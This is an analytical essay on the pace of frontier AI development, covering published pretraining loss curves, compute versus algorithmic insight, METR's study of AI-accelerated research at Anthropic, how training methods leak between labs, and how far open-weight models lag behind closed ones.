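Part of the explanation is probably that labs don't pretrain a new model for every release. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI kept building on similar pretrained models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely advanced in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. A lab could discover better pretraining methods throughout such a period while its loss curve stayed flat. The curve would then drop suddenly when the lab used those methods, and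 the drop would reflect several years of insights.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training compute, suspects that both labs have also continued pretraining older models between releases. In a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, he guesses that new pretraining methods became available in 2026 and are worth about 3× in effective compute. He infers this from the published losses, not from inside information.

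The measurement could also have exaggerated the change. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but points out that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. He also says the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens were 5% longer on this text, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a 5% higher loss per token, so GPT-4's 0.91 would be about 0.96 in the new units. Progress before 2026 would then have been faster than the graph shows, and the acceleration smaller.

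The result also depends on the choice of test. If a lab adds more code to its training text, its model will probably predict the lab's own code better, even if it improves less at everything else. 机器之心 reports that METR found loss began falling about 4 to 10 times faster, while scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, did not accelerate by that much.

### What a loss curve can prove without compute figures

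Raschka would like to see OpenAI's plot again with training compute on the horizontal axis. His request goes to the heart of the problem, which a simplified scaling law makes clear:

L = E + K/(M × C)^b

C is training compute, M is the compute multiplier of the lab's methods, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and K and b are constants. Because M and C appear only as a product, readers can't tell from a published loss whether a lab used ten times the compute or found a method worth ten times the compute.

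Readers can't calculate even the product unless the lab also publishes the constants. For example, loss fell from 0.902 for o3 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If E were 0.3 and b were 0.1, effective compute would have grown about 14×, but if E were 0.5 and b were 0.05, it would have grown about 5,600×. These constants are invented, but the loss figures are consistent with either pair. Better data can also change E or b, in which case the multiplier depends on scale and the simple formula no longer holds.

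OpenAI could do the calculation easily, since it knows its compute and can train small models to find the constants. Outsiders can learn from the curve only that later models predict this text better, and roughly when the improvement came.

A lab could also report a loss that makes its model look less capable than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every Z in the test, so its measured loss is infinite. Kaplan lists subtler ways to raise the loss without harming the finished model, including changes to the learning rate at the end of training. This matters little while labs publish voluntarily, but if loss became a legal or agreed limit, developers would have a reason to inflate theirs.

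We can't tell which company pretrains better from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 and Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve — and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work*, Kaplan says that only the shapes of the loss curves are comparable, because each lab uses its own data and units. Units alone can change the number several-fold. A loss of 0.76 nats (natural-log units) per token equals 1.10 bits per token, or 0.19 nats per character if tokens average four characters. The data also affects the loss, because some text is easier to predict.

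Comparing percentage changes removes the difference in units, but the labs still measured loss on different texts. Anthropic's loss fell by 11% from Claude 1 to mid-2024, while OpenAI's fell by less than 1% from GPT-4 to mid-2024. From then to the unreleased models of November 2026, both labs' losses fell by 19%. Equal percentage falls on different texts can require very different amounts of effective compute, and one lab may have used far larger runs, so the matching 19% falls don't show that the labs now have equally good methods.

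### Equal loss, unequal capability

The disclosures are more informative about post-training. Anthropic published scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, next to the losses. 机器之心 gives these values:

| Model | Pretraining loss (each lab's own units) | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
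| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, mostly because of a much larger pretraining run. o1 gained 15.5 points with no improvement in pretraining loss, and o3 gained 22. This is good evidence that a method OpenAI initially kept secret raised scores more than a big increase in pretraining did. But the gain doesn't come from the insight alone, because reinforcement learning also uses compute, and the loss figures don't measure how much.

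Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so small differences between the companies' results mean little. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise this pattern, because Kaplan was arguing against using pretraining loss as the main limit on frontier AI, and o1 and o3 are the best examples of what such a limit would miss.

### Anthropic's statement about training compute

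Kaplan disclosed in his article that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. He attributed this to very fast algorithmic progress, which he said had been the main source of capability growth over the past few years. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one training run.

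Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that outsiders had usually overestimated the company's compute. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports him saying that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other developers, although it can only guess at their figures. This is the closest these disclosures come to a direct claim of a company advantage.

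The word "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5, the strongest Claude models of the year, all having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and after the disclosure he cut his estimate of the hardware from about 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN cites. But if a smaller Claude model learned from a larger one, as Nesov suspects of Opus 4.8, the smaller model's total may leave out the compute used to train the larger one.

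I think Kaplan's statement, despite appearances, contradicts little, if at all, the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute explains most of frontier performance.

Their data end in March 2025 and their main analysis leaves out reasoning models, while Kaplan describes a period when reinforcement learning became a major part of training. They also relied on public estimates of closed models' compute, which McCandlish says were usually too high for Anthropic. Most of their compute shares describe a model's level of performance, measured from a very low starting point, whereas Kaplan is talking about recent growth.

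By a rough calculation, compute may account for only about a quarter of the 43 AECI points between GPT-4o and Fable 5. GPT-4.5 used about 11 times GPT-4o's training compute, by the estimates in the previous section, and scored 10 points higher. If Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a figure Nesov uses for illustration, it used about 12 times GPT-4o's compute. At GPT-4.5's rate of improvement, that would add a little over 10 points. Even if Fable 5 had used 10^27 FLOP, compute would account for less than 40% of the gain.

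The calculation could overstate or understate the effect of compute. GPT-4.5 probably also had better methods than GPT-4o, so 10 points may be too much to credit to compute. But extra compute may help a model more when it also gets good reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 lacked. The calculation still makes Kaplan's claim about growth plausible, and it doesn't contradict the older finding about levels.

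Neither result shows what share of the improvement comes from secret methods, because the algorithmic progress Kaplan describes includes methods that Anthropic learned from published papers. Showing a private advantage would require comparing Anthropic's compute with that of an outside developer whose model has the same capability.

The statement also supported Anthropic's position in a policy debate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10^25, and its disclosure shows why the current threshold misses capable models. McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, and that publishing the information hurt the company competitively. Both points make the disclosure more credible. However, a reputation for getting more out of each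 chip is also useful to a company trying to attract investors.

Anthropic is still acting as though larger training runs matter. In November it delayed its next frontier pretraining run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nesov guesses that this run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, at least 15 times as much as most of this year's Claude models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

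The most detailed outside look at a lab's progress came a month before Kaplan's article, from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR saw internal performance data for released and unreleased models, as well as training compute and staffing figures, and interviewed about 15 employees.

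METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the confidence interval as roughly 1.3× to 3×. The estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4× when other labs' models are included.

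METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This fits Kaplan's account, since something other than bigger training runs must have sped the company up. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so the result shows that Anthropic is improving faster and does not measure how far its methods are ahead of public ones.

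Readers can't check most of the strongest evidence for the case, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to say when its conclusions depended on redacted material and published a table describing what it could and couldn't discuss.

The redactions show that Anthropic thinks some of this information would be useful to rivals, but not how useful, since a company loses little by redacting too much. The missing evidence might not have settled the question anyway. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to read it.

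Anthropic had mixed incentives here, because evidence of acceleration could impress investors but also bring calls for regulation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that the company had just discussed acceleration in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. It said it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

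There is also a simpler explanation for the acceleration. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps METR measured the benefit of large-scale reasoning training, which reached Anthropic about a year after OpenAI, and coding assistants contributed less to the acceleration.

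The AECI scores partly support this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained only 7.6 points over its predecessor at the same pretraining loss, compared with gains over GPT-4o of 15.5 for o1 and 22 for o3. Anthropic therefore seems to have gained less from reasoning training at first. But reinforcement learning can't explain why Anthropic's pretraining loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026. Its pretraining also improved, through better methods, more compute or both.

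If nostalgebraist is right, the episode is also an example of a method that gave OpenAI an advantage for about a year, even though everyone knew it existed.

### The compute that finds the insights

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic sped up but disputes METR's 80%. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, which leaves research compute. Researchers whom AI has made more productive will want to run more experiments, and the company has a strong incentive to give them the chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

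progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes a lab's researchers twice as productive and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If the lab also doubles its research compute, progress speeds up by another factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, which doubles the overall rate. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. If we apply that split to METR's estimate, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration, research compute for 36%, and other causes for 20%.

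The weak point is the assumption that research compute grew in proportion to AI's help. Chips are scarce, and a lab that gives more of them to researchers has fewer for customers and large training runs. If extra chips became much more expensive, Anthropic would have bought fewer, and more of the credit would go to AI. The exponents are also assumptions, though Tadepalli argues that the main conclusion doesn't depend on this particular formula.

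METR and Tadepalli may disagree partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic added research compute because AI assistants had produced more ideas to test, one could credit the whole gain to AI, since it would not have happened otherwise. One could equally credit part of it to the added compute, since the ideas would have been worth much less without it. Data on how Anthropic's research compute grew would show how large the compute factor was, but not how to divide the credit.

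The same difficulty arises in separating insight from compute. Once a method exists, a lab can measure its multiplier by training with and without it. But discovering the method took experiments, which need chips, so a method that saves 10^26 FLOP in the final run may have taken a great deal of compute to find. Kaplan makes this point when he calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, even though algorithms have dominated recent growth.

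Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly report how they allocate their compute. Several years of these reports would show whether the labs that found the most valuable methods were simply the ones that ran the most experiments.

Greenblatt's formula suggests that a rival developer with equally good researchers but a tenth of the leader's research compute would progress at about 35% of the leader's pace (0.1^0.45). A large cluster would then give the leader better methods as well as larger training runs, and anyone comparing final training runs would credit those methods to insight alone. The rival would fall further behind every year while it had to find everything itself. But if an employee brought it a working description of the leader's method, it could skip most of the experiments and would need only the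 compute to use the method.

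## How unpublished insights reach other developers

A lab loses exclusive use of an insight when one rival obtains it, and loses its advantage over the field when most rivals have it. Either can take weeks or years, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND. The study defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. This definition excludes model weights and raw datasets, but it is wider than the one used here because it includes ways of running a finished model more cheaply.

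Some insights leak more easily than others. A person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode, but not a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines. The risk also grows with the number of employees who need the insight for their work, and with how much an outsider can infer from the model's behaviour. The RAND team saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to guard. For example, the transformer's attention mechanism is among the most valuable ideas in the field, yet someone could give away an idea like that in a casual conversation.

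A rival developer may learn only an idea, such as using reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason at length. Or it may get a working recipe, including the reward design, data mixture and settings. It may also gain practical know-how, such as how to recognise a failing run early and which shortcuts stop working at scale.

### People who leave and people who talk

An employee who changes jobs can bring the idea, the recipe and the know-how, including what they remember of failed experiments that nobody wrote down. The new employer still has to rebuild the method in its own code and tune it for its own models and data. It also gets only what that person worked on or heard about, which may be a small part of the training process.

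Researchers move both to and from the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of people leaving OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French developer with much less compute, but notes that many others move from universities to the richest labs. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Hiring therefore probably spreads insights among the leading labs at least as well as it spreads them to poorer rivals.

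Informal talk usually conveys less, perhaps an idea and one or two important details. The listener has to decide whether to believe it and then work out a recipe by experiment. Even so, the 20 experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently treated human sources as the most serious threat. They worried about bribery, planted job candidates, and employees who say too much at conferences or parties.

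Those experts judged how feasible each kind of leak is. Nobody has published a count of the insights labs actually lose through leaks, and a lab that picks up a useful rumour has no reason to announce it.

### What rivals learned from o1

A released product can also reveal a method. The best-dated example is OpenAI's o1, announced on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed o1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning that taught the model to use its chain of thought well. The chain of thought is the text in which the model works through a problem. OpenAI withheld the training method. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users, partly for competitive advantage. The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers to train on the reasoning.

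Rivals therefore had the idea on the first day, but not the recipe. Several produced reasoning models within months:

| Date | Event | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 | – |
| Late September 2024 | Anthropic gets its own version working, according to hearsay | About 2 weeks |
| January 22, 2025 | DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model | 19 weeks |
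| February 24, 2025 | Anthropic announces "extended thinking" for Claude | 24 weeks |

The two-week figure is the weakest. Epoch AI heard it by word of mouth and thought it plausible. Anthropic may also have been working on similar methods already, in which case the announcement mattered less than the timing suggests. DeepSeek needed at most 19 weeks after the announcement, since it must have had a working method before it wrote the paper.

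OpenAI had exclusive use for longer than any of these intervals, because it had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it. Developers can also have a working version without getting its full benefit. If nostalgebraist is right that large-scale reasoning training reached Anthropic about a year after it reached OpenAI, then rivals got the idea immediately, a recipe within weeks or months, and the know-how to exploit it fully much later.

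Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and, more speculatively, 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. DeepSeek thus seems to have come close to OpenAI, at least on some benchmarks, with a tenth of the compute. But most of R1's total is the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, R1's base model. The tenfold difference comes mainly from pretraining, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek found a way to teach reasoning with less compute. DeepSeek may also have benefited from distillation.

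Some secrets may last longer than a few months. Outsiders could easily notice reasoning models because they paused to work through problems and their scores jumped, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. We have good dates for o1 because OpenAI announced it, and the announcement also allowed rivals to respond so quickly. A lab that used a new method only in unreleased models would reveal nothing about it through its releases.

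### Why a known result is easier to reproduce

A lab that knows a result is possible can search in fewer places and has a reason to continue after a failure. Suppose a lab without that knowledge thinks an idea has a 10% chance of being sound, and that any attempt at a sound idea fails 80% of the time because of bugs, poor settings or unsuitable data. After three failures, the lab should lower its estimate to about 5%, and might sensibly give its chips to another project.

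After the same three failures, a second lab that already knows the idea is sound would conclude only that its own attempts were poor. If each new attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the lab has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten more attempts. These numbers are invented, but they show how an announcement without technical detail can keep a rival from giving up too early.

Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that other athletes soon matched once someone had shown it was possible. In one of its examples, DeepMind showed in late 2020 that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs. Outsiders knew some high-level features of the design, including that it used attention and predicted the structure directly from sets of related protein sequences, but they didn't know the exact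 architecture, the loss functions or the training innovations.

Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to AlphaFold 2. Both teams published their papers on July 15, 2021. On the proteins from a standard prediction competition, RoseTTAFold's average score for matching the true shape was 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, so it fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much. The academics had reproduced the main result from the idea alone, but the details DeepMind had withheld probably still mattered.

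Compute could explain part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP to train and AlphaFold 2 about 3 × 10^21. The RoseTTAFold estimate is consistent with the ordinary 16-bit speed of the 64 Nvidia V100 chips the team used. If the team used the chips' faster matrix units with the same efficiency, the total would be about four times as high, and RoseTTAFold would have used more compute than AlphaFold 2 for a worse result.

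As with o1, the leader in protein prediction announced a striking result, and followers reproduced much of it within months. But protein prediction needed far less compute than a frontier language model does today, so a university team had enough compute to try. The same team could not have tested an idea that works only at 10^25 FLOP, even if it had been certain the idea was sound.

### What it costs to find a method again

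A rival may also discover a method without any hint. To see how much compute such discoveries take, MIRI researcher Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). For each one, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments described in the paper that introduced it.

The totals are very small. The table converts some of them into time on a single H100 chip, assuming the same 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second as the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5.

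| Innovation | Compute for the published experiments | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of cutting text into tokens (2016) | 9 × 10^18 FLOP | 6 hours |
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 28 hours |
| AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer (2018) | 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP | 12 hours |
| RMSNorm, which keeps a network's internal values steady (2019) | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 4 days |
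| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 18 days |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to check the result. The inventors often did need a lot of hardware, though. ZeRO, a technique for training large models across many chips, took almost no compute but required the equivalent of about 50 H100s. Barnett calculates that about half of the innovations would still have been possible with compute capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, or with hardware capped at eight H100s.

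On this evidence, a well-funded university or start-up could have rediscovered many of the methods behind two leading open-weight models. Barnett also infers that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably have enough hardware for this kind of research.

That conclusion depends on what Barnett's totals leave out: failed experiments that never reached a paper, the earlier research behind each innovation, and most later tests at larger scale. The 28 hours for the transformer covers demonstrating it once its inventors knew what to build, so it is a fair guide to the compute a rival would need to confirm a leaked description. A rival starting with no hint would also have to run its own failed experiments, which could easily use more compute than the successful ones.

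Discovery is also getting more expensive. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86× to 3.38×). Computing performance per dollar improved only about 1.3× a year, so the cost nearly doubled annually. If these trends continue, the median compute for such innovations in 2028 will be 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. At the rate assumed in the table, that hardware would need about a month to do the work. A leading lab could do that easily, but most universities could not.

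All 36 innovations in the catalogue were published, and the secrets that remain may be quite different. Labs may be more willing to publish methods they expect others to find soon, which would leave the harder ones secret. Or the remaining secrets may mostly be small adjustments to data and settings, which take few resources to rediscover individually but many in total. The catalogue also excludes post-training, where o1's main advance was made. Barnett's totals make it plausible that many pretraining methods could be rediscovered with few resources, but they can't be used to estimate the resources needed to match a particular lab's private collection.

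### When a rival publishes

DeepSeek's paper on R1 described how to train a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, and the company also released the model's weights. Developers who had known only that OpenAI had such a method could now read about one that worked. OpenAI's version remained secret and may have been better, but other developers didn't need it to get started.

A publication usually describes a method and gives evidence that it works, so readers can be far more confident in it than someone acting on a rumour. They still need the compute and data, and have to gain the practical know-how themselves. Barnett attributes 12 of the 17 innovations catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 to organisations other than DeepSeek, and thinks this count understates the borrowing because developers tend to cite their own work.

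How long a secret lasts depends on the least secretive developer that finds it. Suppose five rivals have each discovered the same method, and each has a 20% chance of publishing it in a given year. If they decide independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one will publish within the year. The original lab cannot lower that chance by improving its own security.

Large labs still follow the academic literature, as Epoch AI points out, and can quickly adopt an idea that a smaller company releases. When a follower publishes its version of a leader's secret method, it removes the leader's advantage in that method without gaining one itself.

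### What one theft involved

The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer is the case of Linwei Ding, who worked on software for Google's supercomputing data centers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded those. This helped him avoid immediate detection, although Google monitored data transfers and restricted the material to employees whose work involved it.

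The government counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. During this period Ding discussed a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and later founded another. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work. Google found the original uploads only at the end of December 2023, 19 months after they began and nine days before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

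The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the stolen files, which covered designs for Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Most of this is engineering know-how rather than methods for training better models, and it barely affects a compute multiplier. Ding's start-up told its members that it had experience with Google's platform and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". But a company with those files would still have needed to make or buy the chips, assemble the machines and write much of its own software.

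A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

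On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

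Ding, an amateurish insider, went unnoticed for more than a year and a half, which suggests that a competent intelligence service could do much more. But his case is a poor guide to how insights about training usually leak, because he left a trail of more than a thousand files. Someone who memorised the one surprising detail of a rival's reinforcement learning would leave no such trail, and prosecutors would probably never hear of it.

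A stolen method is also valuable in a different way from a stolen model. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model straight away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a method is not something the thief can run, but it can improve every model the thief later trains, provided the thief has enough compute, data and skilled engineers. A thief without these could still sell the method to a developer that has them.

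### What protection would take

The RAND team lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain insights, in nine categories. They include stolen passwords, software flaws, bribery, wiretaps, break-ins and compromised suppliers. Six of them, including drawing an insight out of someone in conversation, learning it from a former employee and reading it over someone's shoulder, were not in an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights. The experts thought that even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and several other weaknesses.

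To match these threats, the team proposes five cumulative levels of security:

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know rules, encrypted devices, exit procedures for staff |
| 3 | An insider, or about ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million | Formal separation of projects, monitoring of unusual behaviour, no personal devices for research |
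| 4 | A leading intelligence agency, with about 100 people for a year and up to $10 million | Cryptographic separation between projects, soundproof rooms, strict travel rules |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation, with about 1,000 people for years and up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, no remote work, nobody working on two of the most secret projects |

The team claims only that level 5 could plausibly stop most operations of the last kind. The central principle is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge among people so that a departing employee or planted spy could take only one part of it.

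Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, so separating those projects slows the work that produces new insights. The first two levels of protection are close to ordinary good practice and interfere little with this work. The restrictions at the two highest levels could reshape how a company operates, and some may need government help. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection is expensive but disagreed about whether it is worth it.

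Even perfect security could only stop theft and reduce careless talk. It couldn't prevent a rival from noticing what a product does, finding the method independently or publishing it. Reasoning training could have spread as rapidly as it did after o1 without any breach of security.

### What followers still have to work out

These routes evidently have not given two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), the complete recipes and know-how they would need to skip most research. Both still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI, which concludes that copying has not eliminated the cost of research.

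The evidence on MiniMax's and Zhipu's spending became available when they sold shares to the public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, explain that companies also use research compute to generate synthetic data and to train models they never release. So not all of the spending goes to reconstructing other labs' methods. Some probably goes to original ideas, and some to adapting published methods to a company's own models. We also don't know how much more the two companies would have spent if they had learned nothing from others, so although their spending shows that copying is incomplete, we can't use it to measure how incomplete.

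DeepSeek's costs support the same conclusion. The company reported spending about $5.6 million on compute for the final V3 training run, excluding earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an outside estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the same hardware can serve many training runs and customers. Still, a rival that took $5.6 million as the cost of catching up would badly underestimate what it needed.

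Research on other industries also suggests that knowledge from competitors helps a company but doesn't replace its own work. Epoch AI cites a study in which a 10% increase in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2% to 3%. Market value is only loosely related to AI capability, but the effect seems far too small to make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

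A follower also needs time to use what it learns. Even if it knew every detail of a new model on release day, it would still have to train its own, which might take three months. The leader would keep improving during those months, and the follower would start its next model without knowing what the leader had found in the meantime.

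## How close developers without the secrets have come

Developers without the leading labs' secrets have to do much of their own research, but they are less than a year behind on most tests. Their lag indirectly measures how much the secrets matter, because a large private advantage should leave everyone else far behind.

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. Some followers keep their best models closed, though this made little difference to the comparison in April 2026. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max at 150.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 151.6.

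### The latest lags

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index because it scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days since its release. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

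The 93 days include 29 that passed after Moonshot released the weights. The lag was 64 days at release, and Moonshot had unveiled the model on October 23, only 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. The shorter figures better show how far behind Moonshot was, while the 93-day figure measures the lag in what anyone could download in December. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which was 95 days behind at its release in July. Moonshot therefore seems to have caught up somewhat through post-training, where leading labs still keep many of their methods secret.

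The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The comparison used a cybersecurity version of the ECI that Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them test whether a model can write a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a security flaw.

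*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released during most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. The institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

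Two other measurements cover different abilities. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months on METR's task-length data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

| Measurement | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Progress Index, best open-weight model | December 2026 | 3 months (2 at release) |
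| Raschka, Progress Index, best American open-weight model | December 2026 | 6 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Mozilla, task length | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI, cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, ECI average | January–May 2026 | 4 months |

The measured lag can change by months depending on the index used. SemiAnalysis, an AI and semiconductor research firm, judged that DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o, which was seven months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares V3 with Claude 3 Opus instead and gets a lag of 9.8 months. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 and released a month later, was 130 days behind on Raschka's measure, counting from the day OpenAI announced o1. A single new method can therefore remove several months of lag almost at once.

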